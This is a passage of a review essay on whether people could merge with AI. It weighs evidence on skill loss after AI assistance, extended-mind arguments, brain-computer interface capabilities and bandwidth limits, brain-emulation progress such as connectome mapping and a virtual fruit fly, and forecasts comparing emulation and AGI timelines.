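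Larger experiments give better evidence that people do worse once the AI is gone. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, with 305 people in the analysis, those who had lost the AI solved 57% of these problems and the others solved 74%, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. But the researchers had dropped anyone who did badly in the earlier part, and weak solvers in the AI group could have avoided being dropped by copying answers. So they repeated the experiment with 585 people screened by a test beforehand. The AI group then solved 71% and the others 77%, a smaller gap of 0.20 standard deviations. On reading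 comprehension, with 168 people, the scores were 76% and 89%, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations.

The people who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, although in the second experiment this difference could have been due to chance. In that experiment, those who had asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes and the test came straight afterward, so the drop might reflect missed practice or irritation at losing the assistant, and might not last.

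Studies of real learning have found similar effects. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics. Those who had GPT-4 did 48% better than the others in practice, then 17% worse in an exam without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, in an experiment for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that, among the 52 developers, those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, and were not significantly faster. How people used the AI mattered here too. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write their code scored below 40%.

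All these people were learning or practicing, and it is less clear what happens to experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, which can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas 28.4% of the time before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterward. This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so something else may have changed in the meantime.

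A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no difference between that last rate and the starting rate, although a trial with 13 doctors could miss a modest change.

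These experiments can't show whether the AI had been part of anyone's mind, because a person would do badly on a test whether she had lost part of her mind or was out of practice. But the results do suggest a problem with the idea that people merge with AI by using it more and more. *Doom Researching* distinguishes augmentation, which extends what people can do while preserving or building their own abilities, from substitution. Someone who lets a chatbot do all her programming contributes less and less to the work, without any part of her moving into the chatbot.

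### Whether the notebook could carry on as Otto

If Otto dies, the museum's address is still in his notebook, but his desire to see the exhibition is gone. The notebook also no longer meets the four conditions, because Otto cannot consult it or trust it. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that the notebook was part of his mind, it was part of his mind because of how he used it. It therefore stops being part of his mind when he dies, which is when it would have to replace him.

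A supporter of merger could answer that Clark and Chalmers also extend the self. They write that Otto is "best regarded as an extended system", a combination of a biological organism and outside resources. If so, part of Otto survives his death. But his kidneys could also survive in a transplant recipient, and that would not comfort him much.

Clark puts the living body at the center. In a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes, he writes that "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound", and calls the organism "the core and currently the most active element". Supporters of merger could point to the word "currently". If the outside part grew until it did nearly all the thinking, as Kurzweil expects of the cloud, perhaps it could become the core, and losing the brain would then be no worse than losing the notebook. The case of Otto cannot show this,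 because he is at the center throughout. Supporters would need a separate argument that a person can move from one core to another and still be the same person. They would also need an argument about consciousness, since Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head.

The core could also have been a machine all along, with people extending its thinking. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes that the internet makes this reverse arrangement possible, and *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* develops the idea under the name human-extended machine cognition. For example, an AI agent might ask a person for help whenever it gets stuck, so that the person takes the notebook's place. From the outside, this might look just like a person who relies on an agent, since in both cases the two are in constant contact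 and finish each other's work.

One way to distinguish a person from a tool he relies on is to consider each without the other. Without his notebook, Otto would get lost on the way to the museum, but he would still want to go. If one of a chatbot's millions of users died, the chatbot would go on answering everyone else, and nobody would think the user was still alive in it.

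## What brain-computer interfaces can do and how much a merger would need

A chatbot can contribute to its user's thinking only through the user's eyes or ears, and the user can reply only through the mouth or fingers. Musk wants Neuralink to get around this. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him as saying in an interview, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." A device that joined a brain directly to an AI would be a better candidate for merging than a phone, provided it could carry enough information in both directions. Today's implants carry very little, and most only send signals out of the brain.

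### From a spike to a word

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which an electrode very close to a neuron can detect. Neurons in the motor cortex fire in different patterns depending on which movement a person attempts, even when paralysis prevents the movement. Researchers therefore record these neurons while a paralyzed person tries to reach specific targets or say specific sentences. A program called a decoder adjusts itself until it can use the recordings to predict what the person was attempting. The person can then attempt movements or words of their own choosing, and a computer acts on the decoder's predictions.

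Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech, with wires that come out through the skin. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is trying to make. Language models then turn the sounds into the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthesizer can read the sentence aloud in an imitation of his voice from before he fell ill.

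Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. When he copied sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute if he tried to say them aloud, and 96.5% right at about 50 if he mouthed them silently, which tired him less. In everyday use he rated 53% of his sentences correct without changes, fixed another 13% and let 26% stand as mostly correct. Because a language model chooses the words, a wrong guess can still be fluent English, as in "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which he marked as mostly correct.

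Two older systems produced 78 and 62 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong, according to the review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*. Another kind of implant produces a voice directly, without first producing text. The one described in *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* produces sound in under 10 milliseconds, so the speaker hears himself as he talks and can vary his pace and intonation, but its long-term usability is still uncertain. Each of these results comes from a single patient. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review, found 15 studies of electrodes implanted in the cortex, covering 29 cases in total.

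Neuralink is trying to turn this research into a product. In November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, a trial of its implant for which people with ALS may be eligible. LINK is a pivotal trial, meant to produce the evidence a regulator needs to decide whether a company may sell a device. The FDA has approved only the trial, and success would not automatically allow Neuralink to sell the implant, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Neuralink counts more than 30 participants so far. Will Biederman, who developed the chip in Neuralink's first implants, estimates that about one hundred people have received implanted interfaces of any kind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant*.

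### Why writing is harder than reading

A speech implant sends nothing back into the brain, so its user has to look at a screen or listen to find out what the decoder produced from his attempt to speak. To put information into the brain, a device has to stimulate neurons. Researchers have made the most progress with the senses, where they know roughly what each part of the relevant brain area does. The visual cortex forms a rough map of the field of view, so a current applied at one point on it makes a person see a spot of light, called a phosphene, in the matching place.

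Neuralink's planned vision implant, Blindsight, would use this map. A camera would send images wirelessly to electrodes in the visual cortex, bypassing the eyes and optic nerves. The FDA named Blindsight a breakthrough device in 2024. That status speeds up its review but, as zhangguanghua (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*, does not mean that the device has passed any test of safety or effectiveness. In June 2025 Musk said the first implants would come within six to twelve months. AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight* found in October 2026 that the company had still not reported one, and on December 3 Musk said again that the first implant was close.

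A university project is further along. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center announced that a third blind patient had received a wireless visual implant that the Illinois Institute of Technology has been developing for almost thirty years. Laws (2026) reports in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see* that the implant's developers compare the vision it provides to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. The implant should help patients with some visual tasks, but they cannot use it to read or recognize a face, and they still need a cane or guide dog.

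Implants in the eye rely more on the patient's own visual system. In July 2026 the company Science Corp got permission to sell a vision-restoring eye implant in Europe, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that such implants had failed altogether because every patient was still legally blind, a judgment that now looks too harsh.

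Nobody has a map for ideas like the one for vision. To give someone the knowledge that Lima is the capital of Peru, an engineer would need to know which change across a great many neurons would amount to that person knowing it, and this would depend on what the person already associates with Lima, capitals and Peru. Training data would also be hard to collect. A speech decoder can learn from a patient trying to say sentences shown on a screen, because researchers know the intended words, but they have no similar way to know which brain state a new belief requires. Mistakes would be harder to catch as well. Card's participant can see that the decoder's mention of a video game for whales is an error, but a false belief written into his brain might feel like any other belief.

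Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, asks what would happen if a device copied a pattern of cortical activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors, all shaped by practice with her own body. Jiang thinks stimulation might help her learn faster but would fall far short of installing the skill. Jiang leaves open whether plain facts would be easier to write into the brain than skills.

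### Reading the brain without surgery

Few healthy people want brain surgery, so several companies are trying to build interfaces that don't require it. One of them, Conduit, is training AI models to turn brain activity recorded from outside the head into text. Its researcher Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI to join it in July. Bashkansky (2026), *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, reports that the model's predictions get closer in meaning to what people actually wrote as the hours of data grow. The improvement is logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the data by the same factor. The trend is encouraging for the company, but closeness in meaning doesn't measure how many words are correct, so the result can't be compared with the error rates of implants.

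The rest of Bashkansky's account is prediction. By 2027 she expects to be working at Conduit with a headband that passes her thoughts to an AI agent. By 2030 AI companies would train their models to take in the encoded thoughts directly, and Conduit would have begun work on implants and on writing to the brain. By 2035 the AI would feel "like a sixth sense and another limb". She calls these scenes optimistic but highly plausible. Only the 2035 scene resembles a merger, and it depends on writing to the brain, which Conduit has not started.

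Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded and OpenAI backs, is building an ultrasound brain interface. Its $252 million seed round gives it far more money than most of its rivals, but reflects investors' hopes rather than how well the method works. Bridge Neurotech, a competitor that Biederman founded this year with $13.5 million, was enrolling volunteers for its first human study in October. Its device would image the brain through the skull, and AI models would decode the signals. This kind of functional ultrasound detects changes in blood flow, which lag about a second behind the neural activity that causes them. It can cover much more of the brain than a few electrode arrays can, but it does not detect individual spikes.

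Kurzweil advises Subsense, a company developing inhaled nanoparticles. Oreskovic says the nanoparticles are years away, if they ever leave the laboratory. Subsense plans to begin with medical uses and sell to consumers later.

### Ten bits per second

Better hardware would not necessarily give Musk the speed he wants. Zheng and Meister measure the information in human behavior in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at 5 characters a word. Each character carries only about 1 bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Speech at a comfortable 160 words a minute comes to 13 bits per second.

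The fingers and tongue don't seem to be what slows people down. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to study a cube that could have been in any of 43 quintillion arrangements. Identifying one of that many arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits per second before he made any moves.

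By the same arithmetic, Card's participant produces about 4.7 bits per second at 56 words a minute, before subtracting for errors. Links inside the brain have far more capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, as much as the typist's entire output. *An estimation of the absolute number of axons* (Rosen and Halgren, 2022) puts the median connection between two areas in the same hemisphere at about 6,200 axons, the fibers that carry neurons' signals. The corpus callosum, which joins the hemispheres, has more than 200 million, according to *Cerebral White Matter Myelination and Relations to Age, Gender, and Cognition*. Multiplying these axon counts by 10 bits per second gives the rough figures for the two links in the table.

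| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Cursor control by Card's participant | 2.9 |
| Speech implant at 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speech at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Typical link between two cortical areas | 62,000 |
| Optic nerve, at most | 100 million |
| Corpus callosum | 2 billion |

The figures for the brain are upper limits, because many neurons may carry the same information. They also measure something different from the speech implant's figure, since a bit of neural signaling need not correspond to anything a person could say or decide. Even so, a typical link between two brain areas has about 13,000 times the capacity of the implant.

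If the limit is in the brain, a faster interface won't help much. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it had, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. For Card's participant, going from 4.7 bits per second to the 13 of ordinary speech would be a large improvement, but a healthy person can already communicate at that rate. Learning would be slow too, since someone who took in 10 bits per second, day and night, for a hundred years would end up with less than 4 gigabytes. Even with a perfect interface to an AI, a person would have to follow its reasoning at a human pace or let it go ahead without them.

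Jiang also argues that more electrodes let a computer detect more brain activity, including words the person considered and rejected, and movements they prepared and then called off. These count as the person's words or actions only if the person selects and confirms them, which takes time. In Bashkansky's scene from 2027, she has turned on automatic sending. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about a lunch the next day, and an AI agent starts updating a chart for it. The extra speed comes from the AI guessing what she would want, without her having decided anything.

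### Objections to the limit, and the best case for Musk

Ten bits per second is only a rough figure. The rates Zheng and Meister list range from about 5 bits per second, for memorizing binary digits or reacting to signals in a laboratory, to between 30 and 50 for recognizing an object. The rate also depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) compiles figures that put speech at about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. But an interface built to exceed 39 bits per second would face nearly the same difficulty as one built to exceed 10.

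The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. According to the summary of their comment in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), this control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including it would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the tasks people want to talk to an AI for.

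*The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* estimates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe the positions of 14 groups of joints, with 10 possible positions each, ten times a second. Its author, Matt Angle, works for the implant company Paradromics and has a commercial interest in the question. He assumes that any joint could be in any position at any moment, but in a real body each position follows closely from the last. He has a better objection, which is that a computer may need a very detailed recording to extract a simple message, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a license plate. Another of his better objections is that people want more from an implant than efficient commands. A paralyzed man could play basketball by telling a robot which hoop to aim for, but he would miss nearly everything that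 makes the game fun.

These are good reasons to build better implants, but they don't show that anyone could think faster with one. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so people might have a faster stream of thought that nobody has found a way to measure. This is possible, but the speedcuber's inspection time counts against it, since he could have taken in the cube faster than he could turn it, but didn't.

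Musk's argument is stronger if the aim is to connect an AI to the brain the way parts of the brain connect to one another. In a 2017 interview that Bashkansky quotes, he said that with a tight enough connection "the AI wouldn't be 'other'". He compared it to the relationship between the cortex and the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion and motivation. The two halves of a brain constantly exchange signals that the person doesn't choose, even though the person types at only 10 bits per second. A limit on deliberate behavior therefore does not limit how much an AI could exchange with the cortex. Rosen and Halgren's estimate of 6,200 axons also makes the goal look less remote, because it is only about 24 times the number of electrodes in Card's participant.

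This answers the joke about the telephone, but comparing electrodes to axons overstates what electrodes can do. An axon leads to particular cells, and the cells at its two ends have had years to adjust to each other. Even the corpus callosum needs time to mature, and in six- and seven-year-olds whose fibers there are not yet fully insulated, complex skills learned with one hand transfer poorly to the other hemisphere. An electrode in a speech implant only records from whichever neurons happen to be nearby. Musk's version of the argument also depends entirely on writing information to the brain, and that information would have to be much richer than spots of light.

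### A better keyboard or part of a mind

Card's participant uses AI whenever he speaks, and the language model has some influence on his wording. But he uses it much as other people use a keyboard. He decides what to say, reads the output, and corrects or accepts it. Without the system, he would lose his best means of speaking, but he would still know what he wanted to say.

People with a malformed corpus callosum, the link between the brain's hemispheres, tend to think more slowly and have difficulty with abstract reasoning. An AI that had merged with someone would be more like the corpus callosum than a keyboard, so losing it would impair the person's thinking as well as their communication. For this to happen, the brain would have to be able to use the AI's results without the person reading them first, and brain activity would have to guide the AI's work before the person had put any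 of it into words. A faster connection would not be enough, because someone who could dictate to an AI a hundred times faster would have an excellent input device but the AI would still do its thinking separately from theirs.

### What sets the pace

Neuralink did not say how long LINK would take, but AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) gives a follow-up of 24 months after each operation. Even if surgeons operated on every participant this month, the full results would not arrive until the end of 2028, and they would cover one device that reads intended movements in people with ALS. Blindsight would need its own trials, and a device for exchanging thoughts would start from a much earlier stage of development. AI can shorten some of the work, but not the two years it takes to find out whether an implant is still safe after that time.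 A newer type of neural network, for example, raised the accuracy of Card's speech decoder and cut the time its user spent recalibrating it.

The surgery limits how much of the brain an implant can reach. Surgeons have to open the skull, and each array or bundle of threads covers only a small patch of cortex, so linking an AI to many areas would require many more insertions, each with some risk of bleeding or infection. The implant also needs upkeep. Card's participant depends on other people to connect his equipment, which takes about 20 minutes a day, and the software has to keep adjusting as his brain signals drift. A healthy thirty-year-old would need an implant that lasted fifty years, or several operations to replace it. The maker could also close during that time, as happened to patients whose retinal implants then lost all support.

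Regulators weigh these risks against the benefit to the patient. For a man who can barely speak, 56 words a minute is an enormous benefit. A good typist is twice as fast without surgery, so an implant for healthy people would have to do something that fingers and eyes cannot, which probably means writing to the brain. Kurzweil expects the first links between the neocortex and the cloud in the 2030s. To meet that date, developers would have to progress from producing crude vision to transmitting usable thoughts in the time it takes to run a handful of trials like LINK.

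## Whether mind uploading could arrive before superhuman AI

Mind uploading would avoid the hardest problem facing brain interfaces, which is writing thoughts into a living brain. In the late 1980s Moravec thought uploading was about 50 years away, which would put it in the late 2030s. Recent forecasts are mostly later, and tend to put uploading after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can.

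The timing premise also allows people to merge while AI is overtaking them, so it might not matter much if uploading arrived a few months after superhuman AI, but a delay of decades would matter.

### What counts as an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a brain model a simulation if it only matches the brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. A diary contains far less information than the brain that produced it, so if someone asked the model about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

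People can already train a language model on their diaries. If that counted as uploading, uploading would already have arrived before superhuman AI, but few people would accept such a model as their own survival.

Researchers disagree widely about how much detail a brain emulation would need. According to *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people for possible revival, some think capturing how each relevant part of the brain turns inputs into outputs would be enough. Others think the computer's own components would have to interact physically in the way that neurons do, which might require a special kind of hardware. Anyone who gives a firm date for emulation has to take a side, because a more detailed model needs more measurements.

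### From a brain to a program

The process starts when technicians preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its structures in place, which permanently stops all activity. Some evidence suggests that long-term memories do not depend on continuous activity. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical signals stop, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that these patients recover without major damage to their memory or personality. Short-term memories are less likely to survive.

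Next, the technicians have to make the synapses visible. These junctions between neurons are too small for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. The technicians can cut the tissue into slices a few tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Or they can use expansion microscopy, which soaks the tissue in a polymer similar to the absorbent material in diapers. The tissue swells to as much as twenty times its original size, and a light microscope can then resolve the synapses. Expansion also lets researchers stain proteins that help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Electron microscopes mostly don't show these proteins.

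Software then traces every neuron through the images. It sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or joins two separate neurons, so people have to check the results. The finished map is called a connectome.

A connectome shows which neurons are connected, but not how readily each one fires. Researchers learn this by recording living neurons and adjusting a model's settings until its activity matches the recordings. If a brain was not recorded before death, they would have to infer each neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved challenge.

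Finally, programmers run the model and connect it to a real or virtual body, which supplies it with sensations and carries out its movements. They can test the model by comparing its activity with brain recordings they did not use to build it, or by checking that it reacts as a real brain does when they switch particular neurons on or off.

### The falling price of a map

The first connectome, published in 1986, mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* at a cost of about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million in total. Recent projects on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

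*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026), an essay accompanying the report, calculates that prices would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human for a complete brain map to cost around a billion dollars. Mammals are harder to map than fish or flies. A person takes 20 to 30 minutes to check a fruit-fly neuron, but can take 40 hours or more to check a mouse neuron. In rodents, checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron.

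The estimated cost and time for mapping a mouse brain have nevertheless fallen sharply. In 2023 a report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the work could take 17 years, with imaging costing $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons found the idea of emulating a brain absurd at the time, but now thinks a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million.

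Most of the saving would come from proofreading. The nonprofit E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of protein labels, so that neighboring cells show up in different colors and are easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, is trained on the shapes of real neurons and rejects joins that would produce an implausible one. Schons says it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold, which would bring the Wellcome Trust's proofreading estimate down to between about $90 million and $260 million. A $100 million total is therefore at the optimistic end, and elsewhere in the essay Schons puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions.

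These prices are for mapping a whole mouse or human brain, which nobody has yet done. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped is one cubic millimeter, about 0.2% of the brain, and proofreaders have finished checking only a small fraction of its neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of a human brain. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of them.

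### What nobody has managed to record

Recording brain activity is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has captured every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings of the worm cover about half its neurons for a few minutes while it is held still. When it can crawl freely, they cover less than a third.

Microscopes can record about a million neurons in a mouse 20 times a second, which amounts to 20 million measurements per second. Schons estimates that a human brain would require 17.2 trillion per second, or 860,000 times as many. Better equipment may not close this gap, because light scatters in deep tissue and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest recording neural activity in small animals, mapping the same animals' brains, learning how structure determines activity, and applying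 the results to larger brains. It is unknown whether findings from a small animal such as a fish would apply to humans.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run most AI. The simulation ran at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain, so five minutes of simulated activity took about ten hours. But the researchers had to guess how the neurons were connected, using an MRI scan of one author's brain that was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation therefore had as many neurons as a human brain but did not reproduce that author's brain.

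### The virtual fly

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly looking for pieces of banana, alongside an animation of its brain activity. The company said it had connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The critical essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that Eon wants emulation to help people "flourish in a world with superintelligence".

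Eon Systems gave a much more modest account in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The team had combined models, most of which other researchers had already published. The brain model has about 140,000 simple neurons and about 50 million connections taken from a real fly's connectome. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The body has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory information to the brain model and uses the model's output to move the body.

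When virtual dust collects on the fly, for example, the program activates touch neurons in its antennae. Activity spreads through the connectome until it reaches neurons that trigger grooming in real flies. Separate controllers, trained to imitate the movements of real flies, then move the legs. The brain model affects when the fly walks, turns or grooms, but the controllers determine how each leg moves. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body. Eon's model uses only a handful of them, and the team manually set how strongly each one affects movement. The model also simulates vision, but Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on behavior.

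*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* praises Eon's engineering but objects to the announcement, seen by millions of people, that Eon had "uploaded a fruit fly". The essay describes the brain model as "selecting from a small menu of pre-programmed behaviors". Carboncopies, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation, suggests that Eon may have made a "railroaded simulation", because the simulated fly faces simple tasks one at a time, grooming when there is dust and eating when there is food. A model could pass this test with much of its wiring wrong, since it never has to choose between dust and food or stop eating when it has had enough.

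The critics are right that this was not an upload, and Eon's own article concedes most of their points. But it was more than an animation, because real wiring determines which neurons respond to sugar or dust. That part of the model is a crude step toward emulation. The walking is simulation in the strict sense, because it copies a fly's leg movements without copying the circuits that produce them.

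Newer maps could help replace that shortcut. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, another team finished a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord, in 2025. In June 2026 *Nature* published a study of the fly's entire nervous system. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains that the map shows local circuits coordinating behavior, which challenges the idea that the brain controls everything centrally. If so, a brain model without those circuits leaves out much of what controls a fly's movement.

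It is also hard to say when a fly emulation would be finished. In a collection of comments from the McGovern Institute at MIT, the researcher Brown says there is no scientific consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be. Davy Deng, a doctoral student there, thinks the most promising path starts with the worm.

### Why a model that cannot learn is not yet a person

Eon says its fly largely lacks the ability to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, points out that nearly all brain models have the same limitation. In a living brain, synapses grow stronger or weaker over minutes and hours, and neurons form new connections and lose old ones over days and weeks. Most models keep every connection at its starting strength.

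A human emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for a few seconds or minutes, but after that it could not remember what had just happened to it. People with severe amnesia are still people, but they can usually learn new skills and habits, which a frozen model could not. Supporters of merger who rely on psychological continuity need memories and intentions to carry over from one day to the next. A frozen model could contain everything the person remembered when scanned, but it would never form new memories.

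Programmers could add rules for learning to an emulation, but nobody knows what those rules are. Researchers can see individual synapses clearly only by destroying the tissue, so they can't watch the same synapse in an intact brain over several days. They can study neurons in a dish, but those may not behave as they would in a brain. The rules also seem sensitive to small chemical differences. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, and common antidepressants change how people process emotions. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble what the original person would be like after long exposure to a drug.

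Zanichelli and colleagues agree that an emulation has to capture how a brain changes over time, but according to the memo, the computing estimates in their report leave out long-term learning. Forecasts of when a computer will be able to run a human brain may therefore be for a brain that doesn't learn over the long term.

### The dates side by side

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the first detailed roadmap to whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was still mostly theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues take their distinction between emulation and simulation from that roadmap, and estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons each second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008.

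The date 2064 comes from a later model by Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap, in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). Each run randomly picks the dates when computers become powerful enough, when scanning works and when neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model. Emulation arrives on the latest of the three. Among the runs, out of 100,000, in which emulation arrived at all, the median date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Earlier versions, which used different data on the price of computing, gave 2059.

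Sandberg warned that the inputs were largely guesses, and the one for computing power already looks doubtful. Computing power was the last obstacle in 56% of the runs, and these tended to be the late ones, but Schons now considers biological data the main difficulty. Removing the computing obstacle would make the estimated date earlier. Sandberg thought the hardest part to estimate was how long the neuroscience will take, and that is still a guess.

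Neuroscientists in general are more pessimistic. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a worm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125, and gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075. Only about 8% of the people invited took part, and the available answers jumped from 2095 to 2125, so the human date is very approximate. The survey also predates most of the recent progress in AI.

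Survey respondents disagreed about whether uploading from a preserved brain is possible even in principle. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of neural connections and their strengths. But the median respondent gave a 40% chance that someone could build an emulation with the original's long-term memories from a preserved brain alone. The figure rose to 62% if researchers had also recorded that brain while it was alive.

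Schons is more optimistic and suggests the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for a human one, if models of smaller brains succeed first. Schons thinks the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early. Schons also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not have any one person's memories, and uploading an individual would take longer.

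*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts about digital minds, meaning any computer systems capable of subjective experience, whether or not they came from a brain. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of one by 2050. Most thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but that the first digital mind would probably be an AI made by machine learning. Eighty-nine percent thought it unlikely that any digital mind would arrive before AGI. The sample probably included too many people who find digital minds plausible, which makes their doubt that one would precede AGI stronger evidence.

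Forecasts for AI have moved much closer to the present. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now put AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites, from 2023, has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, which is 13 years earlier than the median from the year before.

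Two co-founders of Google DeepMind expect AGI within a few years. In November 2026 Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). In October, Demis Hassabis was reported to expect AGI within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*). The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

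| Event | Date | Forecast by |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 | Legg |
| AI with the full range of human mental abilities | 2028 to 2029 | Hassabis |
| Full automation | 2040 (median) | Erdil |
| Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 (median) | AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues |
| First human brain emulation, not of an individual | Late 2040s, on optimistic assumptions | Schons |
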